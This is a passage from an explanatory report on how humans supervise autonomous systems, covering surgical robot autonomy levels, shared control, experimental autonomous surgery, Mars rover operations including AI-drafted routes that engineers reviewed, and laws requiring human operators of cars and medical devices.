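| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Selects or approves the plan, then supervises | TSolution One, the knee robot |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises | None cleared in the US by the end of 2023 |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | Nothing | None |

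Lee and colleagues counted 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with new functions. They placed 42 (86 percent) at Level 1, 4 at Level 2 and 3 at Level 3. Their scale has no Level 0, so the da Vinci counts as Level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* relied on the 86 percent figure in January 2026, although that figure excludes robots cleared after 2023.

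The survey's figures are for robot models rather than operations. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with da Vinci robots, which have no autonomy, so robots with no autonomy probably account for an even larger share of operations than of models.

The level is also a weak guide to the danger. Besides the knee robot, Level 3 includes the Mona Lisa 2.0, which positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. A mistake may waste a graft with the hair robot but cut a ligament with the knee robot. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at Level 3.

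### How shared control works

A common version of shared control has three steps:

1. **Infer the goal.** The program lists possible targets and estimates how likely each one is, given how the surgeon has moved so far.
2. **Compute an assisting motion.** It works out the velocity that would take the tool to the likeliest target.
3. **Combine the two.** It blends the surgeon's command with its own:

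u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_machine

Here u is the velocity of the tool and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (full control by the surgeon) to 1 (full control by the machine). Some systems keep α fixed, while others raise it as the program's estimate of the goal becomes more certain.

Blending can reduce the effect of a surgeon's tremor. If the tremor adds a sideways movement of 2 mm per second and α is 0.6, only 0.8 mm per second reaches the tool. However, blending also weakens movements that the surgeon intends, which matters most when the program has the wrong goal.

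### When the machine infers the wrong goal

Suppose a surgeon wants to clip a tube 20 mm straight ahead of the tool. A second tube, which must stay intact, lies 10 mm to the right of the first. The program initially treats the two as equally likely targets. The surgeon first moves slightly right to get around some fat, and this movement is three times as likely if the right-hand tube is the target. The program now gives the right-hand tube a 75 percent chance of being the target and begins to assist.

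The surgeon then commands the tool to move straight ahead at 10 mm per second, while the machine commands 10 mm per second ahead and 5 mm per second to the right. With α at 0.6, the tool moves ahead at 10 mm per second and to the right at 0.6 × 5 = 3 mm per second. If neither command changes, the tool is 6 mm off course after two seconds and closer to the wrong tube than to the correct one.

To keep the tool straight, the surgeon has to push left hard enough to cancel the machine's contribution:

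push needed = 5 × α / (1 − α)

| Machine's share, α | Error after 2 seconds | Push needed to go straight | Share of hand tremor that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 mm | 1.25 mm/s | 80% |
| 0.6 | 6 mm | 7.5 mm/s | 40% |
| 0.9 | 9 mm | 45 mm/s | 10% |

A larger α removes more tremor but makes a wrong goal much harder to correct. At α = 0.9, the surgeon would have to push sideways more than four times as fast as they were moving forwards, and the tool would jump left if the machine suddenly released control.

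A good program treats the surgeon's resistance as evidence about which tube the surgeon wants. If a firm push to the left is 20 times as likely when the surgeon wants the tube straight ahead as when they want the right-hand one, the chance that the target is the right-hand tube falls from 75 to 13 percent, and the machine should start helping the surgeon steer straight ahead. The program has to infer this from the surgeon's hand movements rather than the tool's path, because the machine's own contribution is already bending that path towards the wrong tube.

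The figures above are invented, but an experiment with a learned surgical program shows how much a related mistake can matter. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a program to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. The program needs to know the current phase of the operation, such as lifting or cutting. In simulation, the robot reached the appendix and closed its jaws on the tissue in 81 percent of runs when the program received the correct phase, but in 25 percent when a second program had to work out the phase from video. Runs in which the instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 19 to 50 percent. These rates are imprecise because each condition had only 16 runs.

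The surgeon can remove some of the guesswork by stating the goal. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot assistant that grasps the bowel where the surgeon points with an instrument. It waits until the surgeon has grasped the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and holds it under tension. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen and in 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. Neither of the two general-purpose robot models tested for comparison ever completed the task, and one often began to pull before it had a secure grip.

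### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a software constraint that guides motion like a ruler or blocks it like a wall. Hagenow and colleagues trace the idea to Rosenberg. Of the 195 papers in their survey, 14 used virtual fixtures and 32 used blending.

A guidance fixture helps the surgeon follow a path. The program splits the surgeon's command into a part along the path and a part across it, and reduces the second:

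u = u_along + k · u_across

The tool cannot leave the path if k is 0, and there is no guidance if k is 1. With k at 0.2, a sideways command of 5 mm per second moves the tool at 1 mm per second. A forbidden-region fixture lets the surgeon move the tool freely until it reaches a boundary, for example one drawn 2 mm from a nerve. The program then removes any part of the command that would take the tool across the boundary.

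Most established spine robots do something similar with hardware. According to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, they position or constrain a guide while the surgeon drills.

| | Blending | Guidance fixture | Forbidden-region fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine must know | Which target the surgeon wants | The correct path | The position of the protected tissue |
| If the surgeon's hand stops | The machine's share still moves the tool | The tool stops | The tool stops |
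| If the machine is wrong | It pulls the tool towards the wrong place | It resists the correct movement | It blocks a safe area or leaves the tissue exposed |

If the surgeon in the earlier example had stopped moving, the blended command would still have moved the tool forward at 6 mm per second and to the right at 3 mm per second. Designers can prevent this by making the machine stop whenever the surgeon does, but the basic formula does not include that rule. The fixtures described here only remove parts of the surgeon's own command, so they cannot start a movement. This makes them safer when the surgeon's intention is unclear, and a forbidden region does not require the machine to guess that intention.

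A virtual wall protects tissue only if it is in the right place. Suppose the 2 mm margin around the nerve comes from a scan, and the nerve has since shifted 3 mm towards the tool. The tool can now go 1 mm into the nerve before it meets the wall. A surgeon who trusts the wall may also work faster near it than they would without it. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* reports that tracking and aligning the anatomy are persistent problems even in the spine, where the targets are bones.

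A forbidden region can also obstruct the surgeon in an emergency. If a vessel behind the boundary starts to bleed, the surgeon has to reach it at once and therefore needs a way to switch the fixture off. This override can also be triggered by mistake.

### STAR and autonomous suturing

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, showed early on that a robot could sew soft tissue under supervision. In 2016, its developers used it to join sections of pig intestine in open surgery. *From the operating room to the cloud* reports that its stitches were more consistent than those surgeons sewed by hand.

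In 2022, a newer version did the same operation by keyhole surgery in four live pigs. The software generated suturing plans, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. Its needle placement and stitch spacing were again more consistent than those of expert surgeons. A badly sewn intestine can leak, but more even stitches in four pigs don't show that fewer patients would have leaks.

STAR also worked in conditions its developers had carefully prepared. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* notes that the robot needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. The markers let it track the intestine as it moved, which is one of the hardest parts of soft-tissue surgery.

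### SRT-H and the gallbladder experiments

The system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) controlled a da Vinci robot without using markers. It learned from recordings of people operating the same kind of robot on gallbladders from more than 30 pigs. The recordings contained 16,000 to 18,000 short demonstrations, depending on the account.

The team tested the system on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen before. The task was one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the robot places three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cuts between the clips. This takes 17 steps, including grasping the gallbladder. The system completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders without anyone intervening in its movements, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools.

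Every three seconds, one program, the planner, used the five latest camera images to choose the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", and to judge whether the robot needed to correct itself. A second program received either that step or a correction, such as an instruction to move the right gripper, and generated about two seconds of movement.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner was right about the next step 97 percent of the time and about whether a correction was needed 95 percent of the time. The planner chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70 percent of the time. This was good enough because it could try again three seconds later. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per gallbladder.

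Long procedures need this ability to recover. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the procedure, only 84 percent of procedures succeed. Reaching 99 percent overall would require each step to succeed 99.94 percent of the time. The team therefore recorded demonstrations that began with deliberate mistakes, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

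The robot can recover from a mistake only before the mistake becomes permanent. In a video on the web page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier wrongly reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner corrects it before the applier closes. If the robot had cut the wrong tube, no instruction could have undone the cut. In planning terms, the missed grasp leads to a live state, from which the robot can still complete the task, while the wrong cut may lead to a dead end, although a surgeon can sometimes repair the damage.

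The program that generates the robot's movements takes instructions in words, so a surgeon can also correct the robot by saying "move the left arm a bit to the left" in place of the planner. According to Cosmos, the system learns from this feedback. Spoken corrections are easy to give and understand, but they take a second or two to say, so they suit a misplaced gripper better than a blade about to touch an artery.

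Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on 30 percent of gallbladders would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding on all eight. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped with red dye that imitated blood. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41 percent longer. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene. Nobody needed to, so the trials do not show whether a surgeon could have stopped a serious mistake in time.

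### Live animals and patients in 2026

Yee and colleagues trained a program on 849 recordings of a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, made during appendix removals on four live rabbits. They then used the program on four other live rabbits, with an instrument that cuts tissue with electric current.

The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the program when each phase began. The researchers had meant the program to recognise the phases itself, but its answers matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time on images from the camera used in these operations.

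The program completed three of the four operations and controlled the arms for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward position. A software check on joint limits stopped the arm before the program could act, and the surgical team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The robot arms had to pivot around the point where each instrument entered the body, to avoid straining the abdominal wall. Under the program's control, they never strayed more than 0.84 mm from that point. The limit was 5 mm, and the arms exceeded it that day only while a person was steering them remotely. This suggests that automatic limits should stay on when a person takes over. It does not establish that the program is safer than a surgeon, because people also did the work before and after its short runs.

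Other animal results from 2026 involve less autonomy. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that holds the camera during keyhole surgery. In a live pig, it alternated between following the surgeon's instruments by itself and letting the surgeon move the camera by hand. Mazza and colleagues also tested their bowel-holding assistant in live pigs but reported no success rate. Surgeons have also used remotely controlled humanoid robots to remove a gallbladder from a pig, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

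Surgical robots used on patients are most autonomous when working on bone and teeth. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that drills the jaw and places dental implants while it tracks small movements of the patient's head. Because the jaw is rigid, the robot can use the head's movements to work out where to drill. Soft tissue is not rigid, so this method does not work there, and the evidence for autonomous surgery overall still comes mostly from animals and animal tissue.

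### Who can stop the robot

| System | Who or what can stop it | Where a stop leaves the patient |
|---|---|---|
| TSolution One | The surgeon, with an override button | With a partly milled bone and a leg fixed to the robot |
| STAR | The supervising operator | With a partly sewn intestine that someone has to finish |
| SRT-H | The supervising surgeon, who can take over | No patient so far; in a person, perhaps with a clipped but uncut tube |
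| Rabbit appendix robot | The surgeon at any moment; automatic limits | In the one case that stopped, with the appendix untouched |
| Camera-holding robot | The surgeon, by taking the camera handle | With no new injury, but perhaps with a poor view |

In all five systems, a person in the room can take over. The software also has to be unable to override that person. In *EndoRSI* (2026), an AI coding agent rewrites the control program of an endoscope robot between trials. During a trial, the program cannot change, and the coding agent has no connection to the motors or the emergency stop. Only the operator can end the trial.

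Yee and colleagues do not report how long it takes to stop their robot, and Krieger gave no figure for SRT-H. We can roughly estimate the stopping distance for the rabbit robot, whose controller limited the instruments to 50 mm per second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 25 mm if the surgeon took half a second to react. The arms took another 85 milliseconds to begin responding to an ordinary command, which adds about 4 mm, though an emergency stop may work faster. At 5 mm per second, the instrument would travel about 3 mm over both delays.

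Slow movement therefore makes human supervision much more useful, but it doesn't help with actions that take only an instant, such as closing a clip or switching on a current. It is better to check these beforehand. The rabbit robot could switch on its cutting current only if the program's signal to do so was strong enough twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it.

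A surgeon who takes over must also be able to finish the operation. It is reasonable to assume this of surgeons today, since nearly all of them operate by hand or by remote control, but less reasonable to assume it of a future surgeon who has mostly watched robots work.

### Approving a plan or watching it run

The more autonomous surgical robots in use today rely on the surgeon's approval. Lee and colleagues note that Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which to carry out. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, then supervises while the lasers carry out a programmed sequence.

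A surgeon who approves the robot's plan in advance can take as long as necessary, consult a colleague and change the plan before anyone is hurt. But the plan is based on a picture of the patient that may be wrong or out of date by the time the robot cuts. The surgeon can catch problems that arise later by watching the robot work, if the problems are visible and the surgeon is paying attention and has time to act.

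Whether approving the plan or watching the operation gives more protection depends largely on where the errors come from. Suppose approval catches 80 percent of planning errors, such as an implant of the wrong size, but no execution errors, such as a slipped instrument, while watching catches 20 percent of planning errors and 60 percent of execution errors. If 1,000 operations involve 12 planning errors and 4 execution errors, approval catches about 10 errors and watching about 5. With 4 planning errors and 12 execution errors, approval catches about 3 and watching 8. At these invented rates, approval catches more errors whenever planning errors are more common than execution errors.

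Bone surgery is probably closer to the first case. The knee robot's plan stays valid because the leg cannot move, although the surgeon still has to watch for soft tissue. Bowel surgery is closer to the second, because the tissue moves as soon as the robot touches it. No trial appears to have compared the two safeguards directly, so this judgement is based on how they work, not on patient outcomes.

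A compromise is for the surgeon to approve one small part of the operation at a time. For operations inside blood vessels, the review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system suggest a plan for each subtask, wait for the clinician's approval and then carry it out under close supervision. Each plan would be only minutes old when the system carried it out. But more approvals mean more interruptions, and a surgeon who has already approved many steps of a routine procedure may barely check the later ones.

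This approach is harder to apply to learned systems such as SRT-H, which generate only about two seconds of movement at a time. A surgeon could approve the instruction "place second clip on left tube", but it does not specify where on the tube the clip will go. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if the system also marked the intended position on the camera image and kept the clip open until the surgeon had confirmed that position.

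## Planetary rovers and supervision across a time delay

Engineers on Earth usually learn of a Mars rover's mistake long after it has happened, whereas a surgeon can stop a robot in about half a second. The engineers therefore influence the rover mainly through the plan and limits they send beforehand. Space law obliges states to supervise their activities in space, and on Mars, setting plans and limits in advance is the only practical way to do so.

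### How far a rover travels before a stop command arrives

To stop a rover from Earth, an operator first needs a picture of the danger. The picture takes one signal delay to arrive, and the stop command takes another to get back. Perseverance's top speed is 4.2 cm per second, according to Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, an account of a month of fast driving in 2022. At that speed, with an operator who reacts instantly, the rover would travel this far:

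| Place | Distance from Earth | Delay each way | Distance driven before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 11 cm |
| Mars, on average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 63 m |
| Mars, December 2025 | 362 million km | 20 minutes | 101 m |

Perseverance's navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. The rover can cover those 15 metres in six minutes, so when Mars is at its average distance from Earth, the rover would reach a hazard at the edge of its view before the first picture of the hazard reached Earth.

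The link is also intermittent. Perseverance generally has to stand still to exchange data with Earth or an orbiter, and in 2022 the team often cancelled midday sessions to gain driving time.

### Driving on the Moon from Earth

The round-trip signal delay of 2.6 seconds between Earth and the Moon makes continuous remote control difficult but possible. A slow rover hardly moves in that time, but a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h would cover 7 metres. In the 1960s, Ferrell found that people working remotely with a delay of a few seconds tend to make a small movement, wait for the result and then make another, which is safe but slow.

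Soviet crews on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon in the early 1970s, guided by a slow series of television pictures. They lost Lunokhod 2 in 1973 after they drove it into a crater and it overheated, apparently because soil had got onto its radiator.

In 1996 Krotkov and colleagues described a design for lunar rovers called safeguarded teleoperation. A person on Earth steers, while the rover checks the ground ahead with its own sensors and blocks or changes any command that would take it into danger. If a rover is moving at 0.5 metres per second, an operator who needs one second to react could stop it after 1.8 metres, because signals take about 2.6 seconds to travel to Earth and back. An onboard check that takes 0.2 seconds could stop it after 0.1 metres. The design resembles the forbidden regions used in surgery, except that the rover has to find the boundaries as it goes, so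 it is protected only against hazards that its sensors can detect.

Nobody can steer a Mars rover in real time, so it has to rely on its own checks to handle whatever it encounters along a route planned for a day or more.

### One day of operations on Mars

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Rankin and colleagues describe a planning cycle that divides the work roughly as follows:

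| Step | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | An analyst looks for faults, unstable footing and nearby hazards, then gives a "go" or "no-go" for driving | Sends the most urgent data first |
| Goals | Scientists choose what to study, and engineers choose the general route | Displays maps made from orbital images |
| Plan | Planners draw the route and mark keep-out zones | Turns the drawing into commands |
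| Check | Engineers review the simulated drive and decide whether to send the plan | Simulates the drive and checks the commands |
| Drive | Wait for the results | Chooses the exact path and stops the rover if it exceeds a limit |

Planners can see up to the first 30 metres of ground in the rover's latest pictures and usually choose the exact path there themselves. Beyond that, they place waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and leave the path between them to AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system. A Friday plan typically covers three sols, and on the later ones the rover relies entirely on AutoNav to avoid hazards.

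In 2022 the team also approved drives without knowing where the rover was. Working hours on Earth had drifted out of step with the Martian day, so the previous drive's results arrived too late for planning. The engineers added waypoints to the end of the old route, and the rover continued from wherever it had stopped. It covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way. This approval is weaker than checking a path from a known position, because the engineers have to trust the rover's limits to work wherever it has stopped.

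The rover's uncertainty about its position also grows as it drives, and AutoNav allows for this by keeping it further from the keep-out zones. If the uncertainty grew by 2 percent of the distance driven, each zone would have to expand by about 9 metres after 470 metres, closing any gap narrower than 19 metres. On sol 385, after driving 470 metres under one plan, Perseverance could not find a path between two craters that was certain to avoid both keep-out zones, so it stopped. Engineers worked out its position from new pictures, and it then drove through the gap.

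Perseverance can now do some of this work itself. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 February 2026 the rover compared pictures of its surroundings with an orbital map and corrected its estimated position. The processor it uses for this has faulty memory, so the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 cm. The first attempt that day failed, and the next two gave identical answers. Agreement between runs is good evidence against a random memory error, but it would not reveal a mistake in the map, because both runs use the same one.

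### What the rover decides while driving

AutoNav builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of pictures and searches for a safe path to the next waypoint. It assesses only the shape of the ground, so it can measure a boulder but cannot detect soft sand like the sand that trapped Spirit. Planners therefore have to mark possible sand traps beforehand.

A second program, visual odometry, compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved. If the wheels have turned enough to cover 10 metres but the rover has moved only 4, it is slipping by 60 percent. The rover stops if the slip exceeds its limit. This check can detect a sand trap that neither the planners nor AutoNav recognised, though only after the wheels have begun to slip.

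Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance did more than 90 percent of its driving autonomously up to December 2025. However, by their breakdown, it drove only 75 percent of the distance in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles by itself, and it followed a path sent from Earth for another 23 percent. The higher figure probably includes all driving in which the software examined the terrain, even if it could not change the route. Verma, Maimone and colleagues used that measure in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) when they reported that AutoNav had evaluated 88 percent of the first 17.7 km.

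Perseverance relies on autonomous navigation far more than earlier Mars rovers did. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used it for less than 7 percent of their driving, partly because it made them much slower. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and can drive itself almost as fast as it follows a path planned on Earth. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, the record for one sol (Martian day), and steered itself for 403 of them. Opportunity's longest drive in one sol was 219 metres. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for total distance driven on another world, reaching about 45.2 km, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Breaks Off-World Driving Distance Record* (2026).

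The rover can also choose some scientific targets. A program called AEGIS finds rocks in a picture taken after a drive, ranks them by criteria scientists have set, and points an instrument at the best one. In 2017 Francis and colleagues reported that AEGIS, running on Curiosity, chose the kind of material the scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. A poor choice usually wastes only a measurement, so this decision is much safer to delegate than the choice of a path near a crater.

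### From MAPGEN to planning on the rover

A rover's day also includes photography, heating, communication and sleep, all of which compete for time and energy. From 2004, engineers planned the days of Spirit and Opportunity with MAPGEN, a program that ran on Earth. When they moved an activity on a timeline, the program shifted others to keep the plan within the rules.

Zilberstein classifies MAPGEN as mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program build the plan together. He considers this particularly useful when the program has only a partial model of the world and people have to judge the candidate plans. MAPGEN might show that a drive and a drilling session would both fit into one day, but it could not determine which mattered more to the scientists.

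MAPGEN helped only before the rover began to carry out the plan. If an activity might take between one and two hours, a planner on Earth had to allow two, and the rover might then sit idle for an hour. Planners typically overestimate the resources an activity needs and then add a margin, according to slides from JPL (2025), the laboratory that operates Perseverance.

Perseverance has scheduled its own activities since 5 October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Its onboard planner can start an activity early when the previous one finishes. A more advanced version can also reorder activities, extend drives and add optional tasks, within constraints that people set. The change raised scientific productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet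 boosted rover’s* (2026). Engineers no longer have to approve an exact timetable, but they must state every constraint that matters. If they omit the requirement that a picture come before drilling, the planner may schedule the picture afterwards.

### Routes planned by an AI model

For the two AI-planned drives of December 2025, Anthropic's Claude did part of the planners' job. JPL engineers gave it data and guidance from years of rover driving, and it marked features such as boulder fields and sand ripples on orbital images. According to Anthropic, it then built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

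The engineers ran the commands through JPL's replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes, including one at a narrow corridor where pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did. Perseverance then completed both drives, 456 metres in all.

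NASA JPL described the route as created "without the input of human route planners". That is true of the first draft, but some of what the engineers sent to Mars had human input. The two drives show that the model could produce a usable draft, but not how safe its routes would be without review or how they compare with human routes over the same ground.

The engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend planning routes. They could spend some of the time saved on checking the model's drafts. But if most drafts are good, reviewers may start to check them less carefully, as people often do with reliable automation. Giving reviewers ground-level pictures that the model has not used would help them find errors that are not visible in the orbital images. Giving the model the same pictures would probably improve its drafts but make the review less independent.

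No other AI-planned drive seems to have been announced since then. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, but this may refer to the December drives.

### Safe mode and its limits

Safe mode is meant to keep a rover functioning until engineers can help. On sol 390, in March 2022, a software bug restarted Perseverance's computer during a drive. The rover entered safe mode, and the engineers gave the only "no-go" of that month's campaign. They had to restore information lost in the restart and take new pictures before they could plan another drive. The rover lost four sols of driving, but it was on stable ground with enough power, so the delay did no damage.

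Waiting is less useful when the danger grows with time. Suppose a solar-powered rover has 1,000 watt-hours in its battery. In safe mode, its heaters and radio use an average of 40 watts, while its dusty panels supply 20. The battery will be empty in 50 hours, so the engineers have about two sols to find a solution, which may not exist. A dust storm cut off Opportunity's sunlight in June 2018, and the rover never contacted Earth again. Perseverance has a nuclear power source, so it doesn't have this vulnerability to dust.

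Heat and cold also limit how long a rover can wait. On Mars, it has to keep its electronics warm through the night, even when it is doing nothing else. On the Moon, night lasts about two weeks, and a rover that overheats during the day may need to move into shade instead of waiting.

Difficult terrain can leave a rover short of power. Stopping keeps a rover from digging itself deeper into sand but does not free it. Engineers spent months trying to free Spirit. Because the rover was stuck, they could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and Spirit sent its last signal in March 2010.

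### The costs of caution and error

Nobody can repair Perseverance on Mars, so the time lost to caution usually matters much less than an error would. Its systems should keep working until at least 2031, according to IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*. If it works until the end of that year, it has about 1,800 sols left. By the asking rule, waiting one sol for people is worthwhile if their help reduces the chance of losing the rover by more than 1 in 1,800. The threshold may be even lower, because a lost rover might also be unable to hand its rock samples to a future mission.

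But a limit that is too strict can slow a rover day after day. When Perseverance landed, engineers did not let AutoNav plan paths that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the flat crater floor, but for about two months in spring 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made AutoNav unusable. If this halved the rover's progress for 64 sols, the rover lost the equivalent of 32 sols, and the limit would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing the rover by about 1.8 percentage points. The engineers used simulations to justify a higher limit.

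Human planning and a rover's safety limits can also correct for each other's errors. In autumn 2024, the team misjudged a slope called Summerland Trail, expecting an easy climb because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was so loose that the rover repeatedly exceeded its slip limits and stopped. Planners then found a rockier route along one side.

A few weeks later, the limits stopped the rover on two drives when it was not stuck, because the ground was so featureless that visual odometry could not find anything to track. For the next drive, planners switched off the usual stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forwards. The rover could not have made that judgement, because its software had no information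 about how firm the ground was.

The safer choice can also be the faster one. In 2022, planners could send Perseverance 2.4 km through a field of sand ripples and rocks or 4.8 km around it. They expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres a day on many days of the short route, but 200 to 250 metres a day on the long one. At those rates, the long route would take about 21 days of driving, while the short one could take more than 48. The planners chose the long route, and the rover finished it in 24 drives.

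When scientists want to take a risk, engineers ask whether failure would damage the rover or only stop it. In July 2025 the scientists wanted to grind the surface of a small rock that was likely to turn under the drill. The engineers decided that this could interrupt the work but would not endanger the hardware, so they went ahead. The rock moved and the arm stopped, but the drill had already ground deep enough for the scientists to study the rock.

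## What the law requires of human operators

NASA's engineers check a Mars rover's route before it drives because a mistake could mean losing the rover, but no treaty or statute requires them to. The law requires more of the people who operate cars and surgical robots. Some rules require a person to be present, some require one whom the machine or the police can reach, and some require one who can stop the machine. Others let the machine run on its own but hold a company or a state responsible for the result.

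| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, Article 8 (1968) | A driver for every moving vehicle | In force since 1977; an automated system can satisfy it since July 2022 |
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l (2021) | A person within reach who can stop the car | In force since July 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | A person in the car or a licensed operator, and a company that answers for the driving | Law since May 2024; the government planned to start the main scheme in the second half of 2027 |
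| California's autonomous vehicle rules (2026) | Trained remote staff who can stop the car | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| US rule on prescription medical devices | Supervision by a licensed practitioner | In force |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | A device that its intended users can operate safely | Applied since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Not yet applicable; August 2028 for medical robots |
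| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI (1967) | A state that answers for the activity | In force since October 1967 |

### A person present

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. The drafters did not have software in mind. Germany and the UK are parties to the convention, but the United States is not.

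A newer provision, Article 34 bis, keeps this requirement but lets an automated driving system satisfy it. While such a system is in use, the vehicle counts as having a driver if the system complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets. UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) defines an automated driving system as one that exercises sustained "dynamic control", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. The UK government (2021) explained that the amendment would pass unless a third of the parties objected within a year.

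The convention does not require a remote human to replace the missing driver. International rules instead set a performance standard. According to UN News (2026), a UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires automated driving to be at least as good as that of a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

National rules still require a person in the driver's seat while a system is new or can drive only part of a trip. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver who can take over immediately. A company must normally complete 50,000 miles of such testing before it can apply to test cars without a driver.

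In Germany, the user of a Level 3 car is still legally its driver. They may look away from the road, but must take over without delay when the car prompts them to, or when they notice or should have noticed that the system can no longer handle the driving. The statute doesn't specify how many seconds they have. Few people are likely to have these duties soon. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems because of high costs and weak demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

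The UK act calls the equivalent person a "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the car and in a position to control it while an authorised system drives. The act protects users-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though they keep other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car signals them to take over, the protection ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. If that time is too short, they would become responsible for the driving before they have understood the traffic.

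### The surgeon as a condition of sale

US law addresses surgeons' supervision of surgical robots mainly through the device's label. The FDA's rule on prescription devices covers products that are "not safe except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law", including surgical robots. Makers may sell these products only to such practitioners or on their order.

The rule does not specify how closely the surgeon must watch, or from where. The FDA reviews the robot, its instructions and its intended use, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine or certify surgeons on particular robots. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robots. A surgeon who approves a plan and then pays little attention to the milling might be negligent, but the hospital, the state medical board or a court would have to judge that.

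Most makers of surgical robots get them onto the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This indirectly protects the surgeon's role, because a robot designed to operate without supervision would have no close equivalent and its maker would probably face a more demanding review.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts its duties on the maker too. The maker must reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking into account the intended users' knowledge and training, and must state in the instructions any special training they need. The regulation does not require a surgeon in the room. Hospitals and national laws on medical practice determine who may operate. Neither the American nor the European device rules set a minimum standard for a surgeon's attention during an autonomous step.

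### A person within reach

For driverless cars, Germany replaced the driver with a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person and can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously.

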